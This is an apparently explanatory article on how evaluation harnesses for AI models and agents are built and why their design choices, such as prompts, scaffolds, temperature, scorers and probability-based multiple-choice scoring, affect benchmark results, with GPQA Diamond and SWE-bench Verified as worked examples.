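# Modular Evaluation Code and Common Harnesses for Comparing AI Models and Agents

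## What an evaluation harness does

An evaluation harness is software that tests an AI system. It loads the test items, passes each one to the system, scores the output and stores a record of the exchange. Some harnesses are designed for a single model, while others accept almost any model or agent. A common harness is a single harness that runs every system in a comparison with the same settings.

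Evaluation code raises two questions. The first is how to write it so that it works for many different systems without being rewritten for each. The second is what readers can learn from a score it produces, and whether they can learn more when other systems were scored with the same code. These questions are hard to separate because a benchmark score depends on many small decisions in the code, and results tables report few of them.

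### Terms

A model is a trained network that takes in text and outputs text. It cannot open a file or run a command without a scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and control loop that lets it do these things. A model and its scaffold together are an agent. Claude Code and Codex are native scaffolds, meaning that Anthropic and OpenAI built them for their own models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with an instruction, a scoring rule and, if it needs one, an environment. The scorer is the code, or sometimes a second model, that turns an output into a score. An agent under test acts inside a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that keeps its commands from affecting anything outside.

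The word "harness" has two current meanings. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an "evaluation harness", which runs tests from end to end, from an "agent harness (or scaffold)", which lets a model act as an agent. Many writers just say "harness". Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as a foundation model coupled with an "execution harness", so the "harness design" in their subtitle means scaffold design. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) was prompted by a researcher's complaint that he had heard many conflicting explanations of "harness" and "scaffold" at a conference. The glossary makes a finer distinction between scaffolding (the instructions, tool descriptions and output format) and harness (the loop that calls the model and carries out its tool calls).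 This distinction helps people who train agents but matters less for testing, so here "scaffold" covers both, and "evaluation harness" always means the testing code. When a 2026 paper reports that a better "harness" raised a model's score, readers should first check whether the scaffold changed.

### One multiple-choice question

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), domain experts wrote 448 questions, and Diamond keeps only those that both expert annotators answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. Random guessing scores 25% on average. The best models now have little room to improve. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* lists 92.9% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in December 2025. The benchmark is still useful as an illustration because its code is short and public.

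The GitHub user tadamcz published the GPQA evaluation code that the research organisation Epoch AI uses, about fifty lines long, as *Epoch AI GPQA implementation (based on inspect_evals)*. It uses Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI defines an Inspect evaluation as having three parts: the test items (the dataset), the code that gets the model to answer each item (the solver) and the scorer.

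Each stored record holds a question, its correct answer, three incorrect answers and an identifier. The code lists the correct answer first, then shuffles the four answers so that the correct choice isn't always A. It finds the correct answer's new position and sets the target to the matching letter, such as C if the answer is third. Epoch's file sets no random seed, so the options can appear in different orders in different runs. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* describes computing the order from the question text, which keeps it the same in every run.

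Next, the code puts the question and options into a prompt template. Epoch AI's template includes instructions to think step by step and to end with a line containing "ANSWER:" and a letter. Epoch found four different templates in the four public codebases it looked at. The codebases also differed in their system message (standing instructions that precede the question) and default temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word).

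| Codebase | What the template asks for | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, lm-evaluation-harness | Step-by-step thinking, no fixed answer line | None | 0.0 for models reached over an API |
| OpenAI, simple-evals | Step-by-step thinking, then a fixed last line | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | The final answer as one of the four letters | None | 1.0 |
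| Groq, openbench | A fixed last line | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

These differences seem to matter little for a current reasoning model. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures and got averages between 74% and 80%. With only 198 questions, a spread that size could be due to chance, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. The gap was larger for an older model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported a score of 65%, while Epoch AI measured 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to the settings but could not tell which ones, because developers often don't report their prompt and temperature.

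The harness then sends the prompt to the model, usually over the network to a company that hosts it. Epoch AI leaves the temperature at each provider's default and the system message empty. The length of the reply must also be capped, and some hosts set the cap too low for some tests. For a proper run on GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens (word fragments), but several hosts allow fewer. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies, it retried each failed call up to three times and marked whatever still failed as wrong. For its public results, it normally clears the errors before it reports a score. Server errors could therefore lower a model's score in the host comparison, but they normally don't affect the public results.

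The model returns free text, perhaps pages of reasoning, and the scorer has to extract one letter from it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* why benchmark designers still use multiple choice. People can phrase the same correct answer in many ways, and the best automatic judges of whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Multiple choice avoids this problem, but it can make scores depend on formatting. Epoch AI's scorer gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, and as a result Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% and open-mistral-7b 13%, well below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Those scores measure compliance with a formatting rule at least as much as they measure knowledge of science. Liquid AI's scorer deletes the model's marked reasoning before searching for the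 letter, to avoid picking up an option that the model considered and rejected.

The scorer compares the extracted letter with the target and records right or wrong. A model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so most evaluators repeat the set. Epoch AI runs it 16 times, so a model's score is an average over 3,168 answers. Inspect Evals defaults to four passes and Liquid AI to five. Finally, the harness writes a log. Epoch AI's logs hold every message, the token counts and how the scorer treated each answer. Readers can open them after passing a CAPTCHA, which keeps the questions out of training data. Anyone reading a log can tell whether a model chose the wrong option or wrote its letter in the wrong place.

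### One coding task

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can repair real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built the original benchmark from pull requests, which are code changes that developers propose to a project on the hosting site GitHub. They collected about 90,000 from 12 Python projects and kept those that had been accepted, resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* presents the subset in use today, 500 tasks that human annotators checked for clear descriptions and sound tests.

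A run starts with a sandbox. Each task needs its own because, as Epoch AI explains, the agent must work on the repository as it stood before the original fix. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes container images built in three layers, from the bottom up: language tools, the repository's dependencies and the task's configuration. Tasks from the same project can therefore share most of their files, though the full setup still needs at least 120 gigabytes of disk space. Whoever runs the evaluation must also decide whether to give the agent internet access, since the original fix has been public online for years. Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench Verified* turns access off by default.

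The default prompt in Inspect Evals is a single line that asks for a solution, followed by the text of the issue. The model then writes a request, such as to list the files in a directory. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox and adds the output to the conversation, and the model uses that output to write its next request. After many such turns, the model may have found the faulty function, edited it and tested the change.

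Evaluators can choose which tools the model gets, how the scaffold trims long outputs and what the standing instructions contain. Epoch AI ranks the scaffold as the most influential choice in the set-up, and SWE-bench runs two kinds of comparison for this reason. Its main leaderboard accepts any system, including ones that make several attempts and review them. Its "Bash Only" comparison runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, a plain loop with a command line and no special tools. Scaffolds also change over time. Epoch AI notes in *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so scores from before and after that date come from different test conditions.

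If an agent never declares itself finished, a limit has to end the attempt. UK AISI lists the usual limits as a maximum number of messages, tokens or elapsed seconds. The limit is part of what the benchmark measures, because an agent that would have found a bug on its sixtieth message fails under a cap of fifty.

The agent's work leaves the sandbox as a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. SWE-bench's own harness starts from this patch. Its *Evaluation Guide* specifies three fields per task (the task's identifier, the model's name and the patch), and none of them records how the agent arrived at its change. The term "evaluation harness" therefore covers both code like Inspect, which runs the agent and grades it, and code that only grades finished work.

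To grade, the harness applies the patch and runs the project's tests. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a paper on an open-weight repair agent, describes this test suite as hidden and counts a task as resolved only when the patch passes both the tests that expose the issue and the existing tests. Jimenez and colleagues found a median of 51 tests per task that check that existing behaviour still works. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and the lack of any valid patch all count equally as failures. EvalScope's *SWE-bench Verified*, another implementation, sets a timeout of 1,800 seconds per task.

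Evaluators even have to decide how many tasks to divide by when they calculate a score. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems, while Epoch AI itself uses the 484 tasks it has validated on its own machines. SWE-bench's harness separately counts failures that probably came from the environment, such as a browser that never started, but still includes those tasks in the totals for unresolved tasks and errors. The guide also warns that if someone submits a new patch for a task under an old run name, the harness returns the old result without running a test. For each task, the harness saves the applied patch, the test script, the full test output and a log of its own actions, which an evaluator can use to find out why a task failed.

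Keeping better logs doesn't fix a scoring rule that measures the wrong thing. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects reviewed patches that the automatic grader had passed, and they would not have merged many of them. The sample is small, covering 95 of the 500 issues, but it bears directly on what "resolved" means. An issue counts as resolved when the patch passes the tests, which is less than a maintainer would require. Epoch AI now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed".

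### Where common harnesses came from

For years, researchers tested language models mostly with scripts written for a single paper. Biderman and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, because each group rewrites a benchmark's released code to suit its own model and loses details. Many popular benchmarks also predate prompting language models, so they never had official code for testing models that way. Their example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. Three independent implementations of it gave widely different scores and ranked the models differently.

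EleutherAI, an open research group, wrote the LM Evaluation Harness in response. EleutherAI's *Evaluating LLMs* states that any causal language model (one that predicts text from left to right) should be tested with "the same exact inputs and codebase". Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) followed in 2022 and prescribes a set of benchmarks. By contrast, Biderman and colleagues, who maintain EleutherAI's library, call theirs an orchestration library, meaning it runs whatever benchmark the user picks and supplies careful defaults for how to run it.

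Both projects date from a time when a test consisted of a prompt and a reply. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* traces the change from prompts with a few worked examples, which untuned models needed to follow the pattern, to agents working inside products. SWE-bench spans this change. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to select source files, pasted them into the prompt and asked for a patch in a single reply. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Agents that explore the repository themselves came later, and they needed code that could start containers, run commands and stop a runaway attempt.

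Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that agents pose a different problem from the one HELM and EleutherAI's library solved. A single attempt can use hundreds of thousands of tokens, get stuck in a loop or do damage through a tool, and running a benchmark one task at a time can take weeks. Their harness spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines, records the cost of every call and keeps the scaffold separate from the benchmark. They also found that earlier work had results for four or more of their chosen models in the same scaffold on only two of their nine benchmarks.

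## Dividing evaluation code into replaceable parts

Kapoor and colleagues keep the scaffold separate from the benchmark so that they can change one without rewriting the other. Programmers call code like this modular. Besides separate files, modular code needs a contract for each part that specifies what the part receives, what it returns and which details of the other parts it can depend on. For example, a scorer that takes a model's final answer and the correct answer and returns right or wrong will work for any model. If the scorer also checks the model's name to decide how to read the answer, someone has to edit it for every new model.

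### One task, two models, two scaffolds

The pseudo-code below runs one task with two models and two scaffolds. The agent has to count the customers in a file of orders and write the number to another file.

```python
task = {"instruction": "Count the distinct customers in /orders.csv. "
                       "Write the number to /answer.txt.",
        "image": "orders-machine", "max_calls": 50}

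def score(sandbox):
    return sandbox.read("/answer.txt") == "1482"

def shell_loop(model, instruction, sandbox, max_calls):
    history = [instruction]
    for _ in range(max_calls):
        reply = model(history)
        history.append(reply)
        if reply.command is None:
            break
        history.append(sandbox.run(reply.command))
    return history

def plan_first(model, instruction, sandbox, max_calls):
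    plan = model([instruction, "Write a plan. Run nothing yet."])
    return shell_loop(model, instruction + plan.text, sandbox, max_calls - 1)

for model in [model_a, model_b]:
    for scaffold in [shell_loop, plan_first]:
        sandbox = start(task["image"])
        history = scaffold(model, task["instruction"], sandbox, task["max_calls"])
        log(model, scaffold, history, score(sandbox))
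```

A model here is a function that takes the conversation so far and returns a reply, which may contain a command. A scaffold takes a model, an instruction, a sandbox and a limit on model calls, and returns the history of the attempt. The scorer takes only the sandbox, not the names of the model and scaffold, so it applies the same rule to all four combinations.

The call limit is part of the task, so `plan_first` subtracts its planning call from the limit. Otherwise, `plan_first` would get 51 calls and the other scaffold 50.

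To add a third model, a programmer writes one function that sends the conversation to the new model and returns its reply in the expected form, then adds the model's name to the list. The task, the scaffolds and the scorer don't change.

### The same test with a branch for each model

Test code is often written for one model and later extended to others. The example below shows the same test written for model A and then extended to model B, which has no built-in way to call tools.

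```python
def evaluate(name):
    sandbox = start("orders-machine")
    if name == "model_a":
        vendor_a.chat(QUESTION, tools=[sandbox.run], max_calls=50)
        return sandbox.read("/answer.txt") == "1482"
    if name == "model_b":
        text = QUESTION + " Start each command with RUN:"
        for _ in range(30):
            reply = vendor_b.complete(text)
            if "RUN:" not in reply:
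                return "1482" in reply
            text += reply + sandbox.run(reply.split("RUN:")[1])
```

This code works and each branch looks reasonable on its own, but model A gets 50 calls and model B gets 30. Model A must write the right number to the file, while model B passes if the number appears anywhere in its last message, even if it never writes the file. A gap between their scores could come from the models, the limits or the scoring rules.

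Calling `evaluate("model_c")` starts a sandbox, matches neither branch and returns `None`, which Python treats as false. A script that counts the true results would give model C a zero without ever having called it. To fix this, the programmer has to copy one of the branches or write a new one. If they copy A's, model C is comparable with A but not with B. A second scaffold would need new code inside every branch. And if a recount showed that the file holds 1,481 customers, the programmer would have to correct the number in each branch and could miss one.

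In the modular version, someone still has to translate each model company's message format, but that translation is confined to the model functions, where it can't change the limit or the scoring rule.

Real evaluation harnesses follow the same idea, but they divide the work in different places. The four below cover most of the range.

### The LM Evaluation Harness: tasks as configuration files

EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness uses the word "task" for a benchmark together with its prompt and scoring rules. Defining a task usually takes a configuration file and no programming. The harness's *Concepts & Architecture* describes the main fields: a template that turns each dataset record into a prompt, a template for the correct answer and, for multiple choice, a list of options. The harness builds one or more requests from each record and passes them to a model back end, the code that communicates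 with a particular kind of model. Each request specifies whether the model should generate text or the back end should calculate the probability the model assigns to a given text.

According to LM Evaluation Harness' *LM Base Class*, back ends take in and return plain text, and neither tasks nor back ends should depend on how a model splits text into tokens. A task file therefore needs no information about the model that will run it.

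The documentation's example LM Evaluation Harness configuration for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is only sixteen lines long. The prompt consists of "Question:", the problem and "Answer:". The model generates text without random sampling until it produces a blank line, and an exact-match metric compares the text with the reference answer.

Filters clean up the model's raw text before it reaches the metric. A filter might extract the last number or take a majority vote over repeated answers. The harness then scores each response, reduces repeated runs of the same question to one result and combines the results for all questions into a single figure. Because filters are separate from the metric, an author can apply two extraction rules to the same responses and see how much the score depends on the extraction. In older versions, the task object did part of the scoring. Version 0.5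 moved the whole sequence into a separate scorer, as the LM Evaluation Harness migration guide explains.

According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Configuration Reference*, a task file can set the number of worked examples in the prompt, the temperature, the maximum length of the reply and the first words of the model's answer. This makes a test easy to publish and repeat, because one short file holds most of the choices that affect a score. But the file has no separate place for tools or a control loop, so anyone who wanted to test an agent this way would have to wrap the agent as if it were a model back end.

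### Inspect: the scaffold as a solver

Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute now develops with the company Meridian Labs, puts the scaffold in a separate component called the solver. The simplest solver in the *Inspect* documentation sends the prompt to the model and collects the reply. Users can also chain solvers, and one of the institute's examples has the model reason step by step, then answer, then criticise its own answer. A full agent with tools can also serve as the solver.

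Solvers are interchangeable because each one receives a shared record called the task state, changes it and returns it. The task state holds the messages so far, the model's latest output and any extra data about the item. The scorer receives the final state and the target and returns a score. Inspect also writes a log in a standard format, so the same viewer and analysis tools work for every evaluation.

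A UK AI Security Institute tutorial uses a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent searches a sandboxed computer for a hidden string. A single Task object contains the dataset, the agent's prompt, its two tools (a command line and Python), the scorer, and limits of three answer attempts and thirty messages. The scaffold is a separate argument, so another author can replace it. Still, most people will run the scaffold that the benchmark's author chose, because it comes with the benchmark.

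Some of Inspect's parts also work only in pairs. The built-in multiple-choice solver formats the question, and a matching scorer reads the chosen letter. Someone who replaces the solver but keeps the scorer has to check that the new solver puts the answer where the scorer reads it.

### Harbor: tasks as folders

Harbor comes from the team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Harbor's *Overview* defines a task as a folder with an instruction, an environment specification, a test script and usually a reference solution. Harbor tasks contain no scaffold. Each one is a single test item, whereas a task in Inspect or the LM Evaluation Harness is a whole benchmark.

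The test script can use any method, as long as it writes a number to a fixed location in the environment. Nothing in the folder depends on Harbor's own code, so other software can read it. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes how TRL, a library for training models, does this. TRL starts the task's sandbox, lets the model work and runs the test script once at the end to get a reward.

The agent's interface is equally short. In Harbor's *Core Concepts*, an agent is a program with a `run` function that receives the instruction, the environment and an object in which to record details such as token counts. The function returns nothing, and the tests check the environment for the results of the agent's work. The user names the dataset, model and agent separately when starting a run.

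The reference solution lets developers test a task without a model. Harbor has an "oracle" agent that executes the solution script, and people who convert an existing benchmark to the Harbor format must show that the oracle gets full marks on every task. If the oracle fails a task, the fault lies in the environment, the tests or the solution.

Separating the task cleanly from the agent does not fix a task whose instruction and tests are inconsistent. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a SWE-bench Pro task whose tests check for particular identifiers and log messages missing from the instruction. A task from CRustBench, where agents translate C programs into Rust, rejects correct and memory-safe translations if their function signatures differ from a hand-written reference. The oracle passes such tests because the reference solution contains the expected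 details, but an agent has only the instruction to work from.

### olmo-eval: a runtime that users can swap

In June 2026, Ai2, the research institute behind the open Olmo models, released *olmo-eval*, a framework intended for people who are still training a model and need to run the same tests on one checkpoint after another. A task holds the dataset, the request format, the sampling settings and the scoring. Everything about how the model runs goes into a second object, which holds the connection to the model, the tools, the scaffold, the sandboxes and any helper models. Ai2 calls this second object a "harness", but that word already has two other meanings, so "runtime" is a clearer name.

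Users swap the runtime with one command-line option. Ai2's example runs a set of factual questions with the model alone, then runs the same questions and scoring with a search tool. The search tool changes the ability under test from recalling facts to finding them, so Ai2's description of this as changing how a task runs "without changing what it measures" is true only of the questions and the scoring rule. The two scores are useful side by side, as long as nobody treats them as measurements of the same skill.

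olmo-eval also has a route for benchmarks that don't fit its division. Some agent benchmarks already have their own control loop and scoring, and rewriting them is slow and risks changing the results. Ai2 provides a thin wrapper that leaves such a benchmark's code alone and stores its results in the same format as all the others. This gives users a common record but not common conditions. If the benchmark keeps its own loop, swapping olmo-eval's runtime can't replace that loop.

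Ai2 contrasts its framework, olmo-eval, with Harbor, which runs every task in a container. olmo-eval runs simple question sets directly, which uses fewer resources, and starts a container only for benchmarks that need one. Ai2 also describes Harbor as reporting one overall score per model, but this contrast is weaker because Harbor's documentation describes a viewer that compares runs task by task.

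### Where the designs draw the line

| Design | Prompt | Tools and control loop | What the scorer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Evaluation Harness | In the task | No separate place | The model's filtered response and the reference answer |
| Inspect | Question in the dataset, further instructions in the solver | In the solver, which the task names | The final task state and the target |
| Harbor | Instruction in the task, further instructions in the agent | In the agent, outside the task | The environment after the agent has finished |
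| olmo-eval | In the task | In the runtime, outside the task | The model's answer and the reference answer, unless the benchmark keeps its own scoring |

The differences become visible when someone moves a benchmark from one design to another. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* describes how its converter turns Harbor tasks into Inspect evaluations. A Harbor task becomes one sample in an Inspect dataset, its test script becomes the scorer, and its reference solution becomes a special solver for checking the set-up. Most parts have an obvious counterpart, but the converter ignores any time limit the Harbor task sets for the agent. An agent that runs out of time in Harbor may therefore succeed on the same task in Inspect, even though the instruction and tests are unchanged.

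Harnesses also differ in where they put sampling settings. The LM Evaluation Harness and olmo-eval let the task set the temperature. In Harbor, temperature can be an agent option, and Harbor lists a default of 0.7 for Terminus-2, its reference scaffold. Two scaffolds with different defaults would run the same model at different temperatures unless the user set them to match.

Harbor's placement is best for comparing scaffolds, because its tasks include no scaffold that might favour one of them. The LM Evaluation Harness works better for single-reply tests, because a reader can find nearly every choice in one file. None of the four placements settles what to do with material that belongs on both sides.

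### Prompts that belong to the task and the scaffold

In the customer-counting example, "Write the number to /answer.txt" belongs to the task because the scorer reads that file. "Write a plan" belongs to the scaffold because the scorer doesn't need it. This suggests testing any sentence in a prompt by checking whether the scorer would still mark a correct answer as correct if another scaffold left that sentence out.

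One sentence in Inspect's own tutorial fails this test. In the example for MATH, a set of competition problems, the instruction to write a line beginning with "ANSWER:" is in the solver's prompt template, and the scorer searches the reply for that line. If someone replaces the solver with an agent and doesn't copy the instruction, the scorer finds no such line and marks the item incorrect, with the explanation "No answer." The agent would then look bad at maths in a results table. Putting the instruction in each item's question would prevent this.

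Other sentences help the model but are not needed for scoring. Worked examples are the most common case. The LM Evaluation Harness and olmo-eval both treat them as part of the task, and Ai2 names each version, such as "3shot" for three examples and "zero" for none, so that each score is labeled with the version used. A request to reason step by step could go in an LM Evaluation Harness task or in an Inspect solver. Either placement is acceptable, but two groups that choose differently will get different results when they swap scaffolds, because replacing the solver removes a request placed there but keeps one placed in the task.

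Task authors sometimes add an instruction to correct a scaffold's habits. For example, some coding agents ask for permission before editing a file, and no one is there to answer during a test. The Harbor guide for converting benchmarks allows small changes, such as telling the agent to write files without asking, provided that the original benchmark gets the same change when the two versions are compared. Because the instruction has to go in the task, every other agent reads it too. The guide asks for a record of such changes in the benchmark's documentation, which is probably the most anyone can do about them.

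### Simulated users and other helper models

Some tests measure how well an agent works with a person who explains the job bit by bit. Hiring people for thousands of attempts would be slow and expensive, so a second model plays the user. In the Harbor version, only the simulated user receives the task's instruction, so the agent under test has to learn what to do through conversation. The usual test script then checks the result.

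This breaks the contract in which the evaluation harness gives the agent a fixed instruction. The agent's instructions now depend on another model, which may phrase a requirement badly or omit it, but the test script checks for the requirement either way. The simulated user is a model with a scaffold, but in the test it counts as part of the environment.

Harbor deals with this by dividing the user's prompt into three parts, each from a different source. The persona, which describes how the user behaves, comes from the benchmark or from whoever runs the test. The instructions for sending messages to the agent come from Harbor. The job itself comes from the task and is the only part without its own override option, although a Harbor user can replace the template that joins the three parts.

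The division makes clear who can change which words, but it doesn't specify which model plays the user. Harbor's introductory example uses the same Claude model as both user and agent. If an evaluator then switched both roles to a GPT model, the new agent would face a different user, and the scores would reflect both changes. To compare agents, the evaluator has to keep the user's model, scaffold and persona fixed, as well as the test files. Any agent can play the user, but Harbor currently supports only Claude Code and Gemini CLI as the agent under test in these conversations.

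The same problem arises with models that grade answers. In Inspect, the standard model-based scorer for factual answers uses the model under test as the grader unless the user specifies another, which the UK AI Security Institute tutorial shows how to do on the command line. If an evaluator compares two models and forgets this option, each model grades its own answers, so the two runs have different graders even though the scorer code is the same. Harbor tasks can specify a grading model in their configuration, as the Meridian Labs page shows, so that the grader stays the same when the agent changes.

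### Scorers that need the agent's whole history

The scorer in the customer-counting example checks only the final file, so it can't detect whether the agent counted the customers, guessed, or deleted something and then restored it. A test for that kind of behaviour needs the history of the attempt.

Inspect's contract covers this case because the task state passed to the scorer includes the messages. Harbor's basic contract doesn't, because its tests examine the environment after the agent has finished. Since May 2026, Harbor's test scripts can also run in a separate sandbox, which protects them from interference by the agent but further limits what they can examine. They can then access only the files that the task lists for copying, and no running processes (Harbor, 2026).

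One remedy is to treat the history as another file with a standard format. The Harbor format records each step of an attempt, with its messages, tool calls, results and token counts. Harbor lists six scaffolds that produce these files automatically, including Claude Code, Codex and Terminus-2. Grading models, which Harbor calls "judges", can then evaluate the record.

A scorer that reads this file depends on the scaffold again, because the scaffold, or code written for it, produces the record. Even the simple `plan_first` scaffold above produces an incomplete record, because it returns the history of the main loop without the separate request for a plan. When a conversation gets too long for the model, Terminus-2 replaces most of it with a summary. By default, the main record still reads like one continuous conversation, and nobody can reconstruct from it exactly what the model saw after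 the summary. A scorer that checks whether the agent ignored an earlier warning could therefore give the wrong answer, because the warning might no longer have been in the model's context. An optional setting splits the record at each summary and preserves the exact exchanges.

Alternatively, the environment can record what the agent does. For example, to test whether an agent sent forbidden requests to a server, the server can run in a separate container and log the requests it receives. The scorer can then read that log instead of relying on the agent's account. In the separate-sandbox mode, Harbor stops the agent's container before collecting these logs so that leftover processes can't interfere. This approach preserves the contract between task and scaffold, since any agent that contacts the server leaves the same kind of evidence. But log collection can fail without stopping the test,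 so the scorer has to distinguish a missing log from an empty one. The log also covers only requests that reach the server, so the scorer still needs the scaffold's record to determine whether the agent considered a forbidden request and decided against it.

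## One interface for base, chat and reasoning models

In the customer-counting example, a model is a function that takes a conversation and returns a reply. This suits a chat model, which is trained on exchanges between a user and an assistant. A base model has only learned to continue text, so it may follow an exam question with another question instead of an answer. A reasoning model writes pages of working before its answer, so the evaluation harness has to allow a long enough output for both and then separate the answer from the working.

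Models also differ in whether users can see their probabilities. Anyone running an open model on their own machine can look up the probability it assigns to any text, but many companies that sell access over a network return only the generated text. Tests that need probabilities can't run on those models, and requiring neatly formatted replies instead can make a weak base model appear to have learned nothing.

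### Request types

At each point in a text, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. A harness can use these probabilities to measure how likely a given continuation is, or to pick one token after another and so produce new text. EleutherAI's *Custom Model Backend* turns this into three functions that every model back end must provide:

- `loglikelihood` takes a context and a continuation. It returns the logarithm of the continuation's probability, and whether the model would have written exactly that continuation by always choosing the likeliest token.
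- `loglikelihood_rolling` takes a single text and returns the log-probability of all of it. Researchers use it to measure how well a model predicts ordinary prose.
- `generate_until` takes a prompt and generation settings. It returns the text the model writes before it reaches a stop string or the maximum length.

The probability of a continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, which avoids extremely small numbers. The harness handles multiple choice without a separate function by sending one `loglikelihood` request per option and comparing the results.

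Chat models also need their input in the format used in their training, with markers that show who is speaking. To support this, a back end needs three more functions, which identify the format, return it and apply it to a list of messages. Without them, users can't add a system message or present worked examples as earlier turns of a conversation.

### Three ways to score one question

Suppose the question is "What causes the tides?" and the options are (A) wind, (B) the gravity of the Moon and Sun, (C) earthquakes and (D) the Earth's magnetic field. The probabilities in this example are invented.

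The harness can compare the probabilities of the four option letters after a prompt that shows the question and the labelled options and ends with "Answer:". If the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.15, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05, the harness records B, which is correct. It ignores the other half of the probability, which belongs to tokens that aren't option letters, even if one of them, such as "The", has a probability of 0.40.

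Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) point out in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models, that most tokenizers use different tokens for a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space. Their prompts put a space before each option's label so that it matches the token the model should produce as its answer.

The harness can instead compare the probabilities of the full answers. In the version that Gu and colleagues call the cloze formulation, the prompt contains the question but no options, and the harness computes the probability of each answer as a continuation of the prompt.

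| Answer | Log-probability | Characters, including the space before it | Log-probability per character | Log-probability without the question | Gain from the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wind | −5.0 | 5 | −1.00 | −9.0 | 4.0 |
| the gravity of the Moon and Sun | −9.6 | 32 | −0.30 | −22.0 | 12.4 |
| earthquakes | −7.2 | 12 | −0.60 | −11.0 | 3.8 |
| the Earth's magnetic field | −13.5 | 27 | −0.50 | −20.5 | 7.0 |

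The answer "wind" has the highest log-probability, largely because it is short and every extra token multiplies in another probability below one. Dividing by length corrects for this, and the right answer then scores highest. EleutherAI reports accuracy without this correction as `acc` and accuracy with log-probabilities divided by byte length as `acc_norm`. It rejected dividing by the number of tokens because the result would depend on how a model splits text. For example, a log-probability of −9.6 for the correct answer becomes −1.2 per token for a model that splits the answer into 8 tokens and −0.8 for one that splits it into 12.

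The last column shows another correction, which subtracts the log-probability the answer would have after the word "Answer:" alone. This helps when a correct answer contains unusual words, but it takes an extra request per option. Gu and colleagues use it for three of their ten benchmarks and divide the log-probability by the number of characters for five. The other two need no correction. One of them, BoolQ, has only "yes" and "no" as answers, and dividing by length would favour "yes" because it has one more letter. The cloze formulation also can't handle an option such as "none of the above", because the prompt doesn't list the other options.

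Finally, the harness can let the model write a reply and search it for an option letter. The multiple-choice solver built into the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect works this way. In the example, a model that always picks the likeliest token would start with "The" and might write "The gravity of the Moon and Sun." The answer is correct but contains no option letter, so a strict scorer marks it wrong. The same model therefore passes when scored by letter or by length-corrected answer text, and fails when scored by uncorrected answer text or by generated text.

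### Weak and strong base models

The best method depends on the model. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, with both letters and cloze. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models scored close to chance with letters but above chance with cloze. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze.

A letter test partly measures whether the model has learned the format. When Gu and colleagues followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training, its letter score on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, though its cloze score began rising earlier. Biderman and colleagues found a larger gap in GPT-NeoX-20B, which scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy with cloze and 26.5% with letters. They suggest that if letters had been the convention when the model came out, people might have concluded that its training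 data was worthless.

OLMES therefore runs both versions and keeps the higher score. This is sensible for choosing between base models, but two scores in the same table may come from different formats. In the OLMES results for ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 7B scores 54.2% with cloze and Llama 2 13B scores 67.3% with letters. Hugging Face's leaderboard used cloze for both, with 25 worked examples instead of five, and the scores were 53.1% and 59.4%. Some of the 13-point gap in OLMES probably comes from the larger model's ability to use the letter format. Gu and colleagues mark every letter score in their table, so readers can see where the format changes. Keeping the higher of two noisy scores also raises results slightly when the two are close.

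### When an API hides probabilities

EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* lists the request types each back end can handle. The back ends for OpenAI's chat API, Anthropic and LiteLLM (a library that connects to more than 100 providers) can only generate text, so the harness can't compare the probabilities of answer letters or full answers and has to extract the answer from a written reply.

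An API that reveals the probabilities of the tokens it generates may still not let the harness score "the gravity of the Moon and Sun", because scoring requires probabilities for text that the harness supplies. EleutherAI's table also lists a back end, for the ONNX Runtime software, that returns probabilities but can't generate text. Before planning a comparison, evaluators have to check that every model can handle the request type the benchmark uses.

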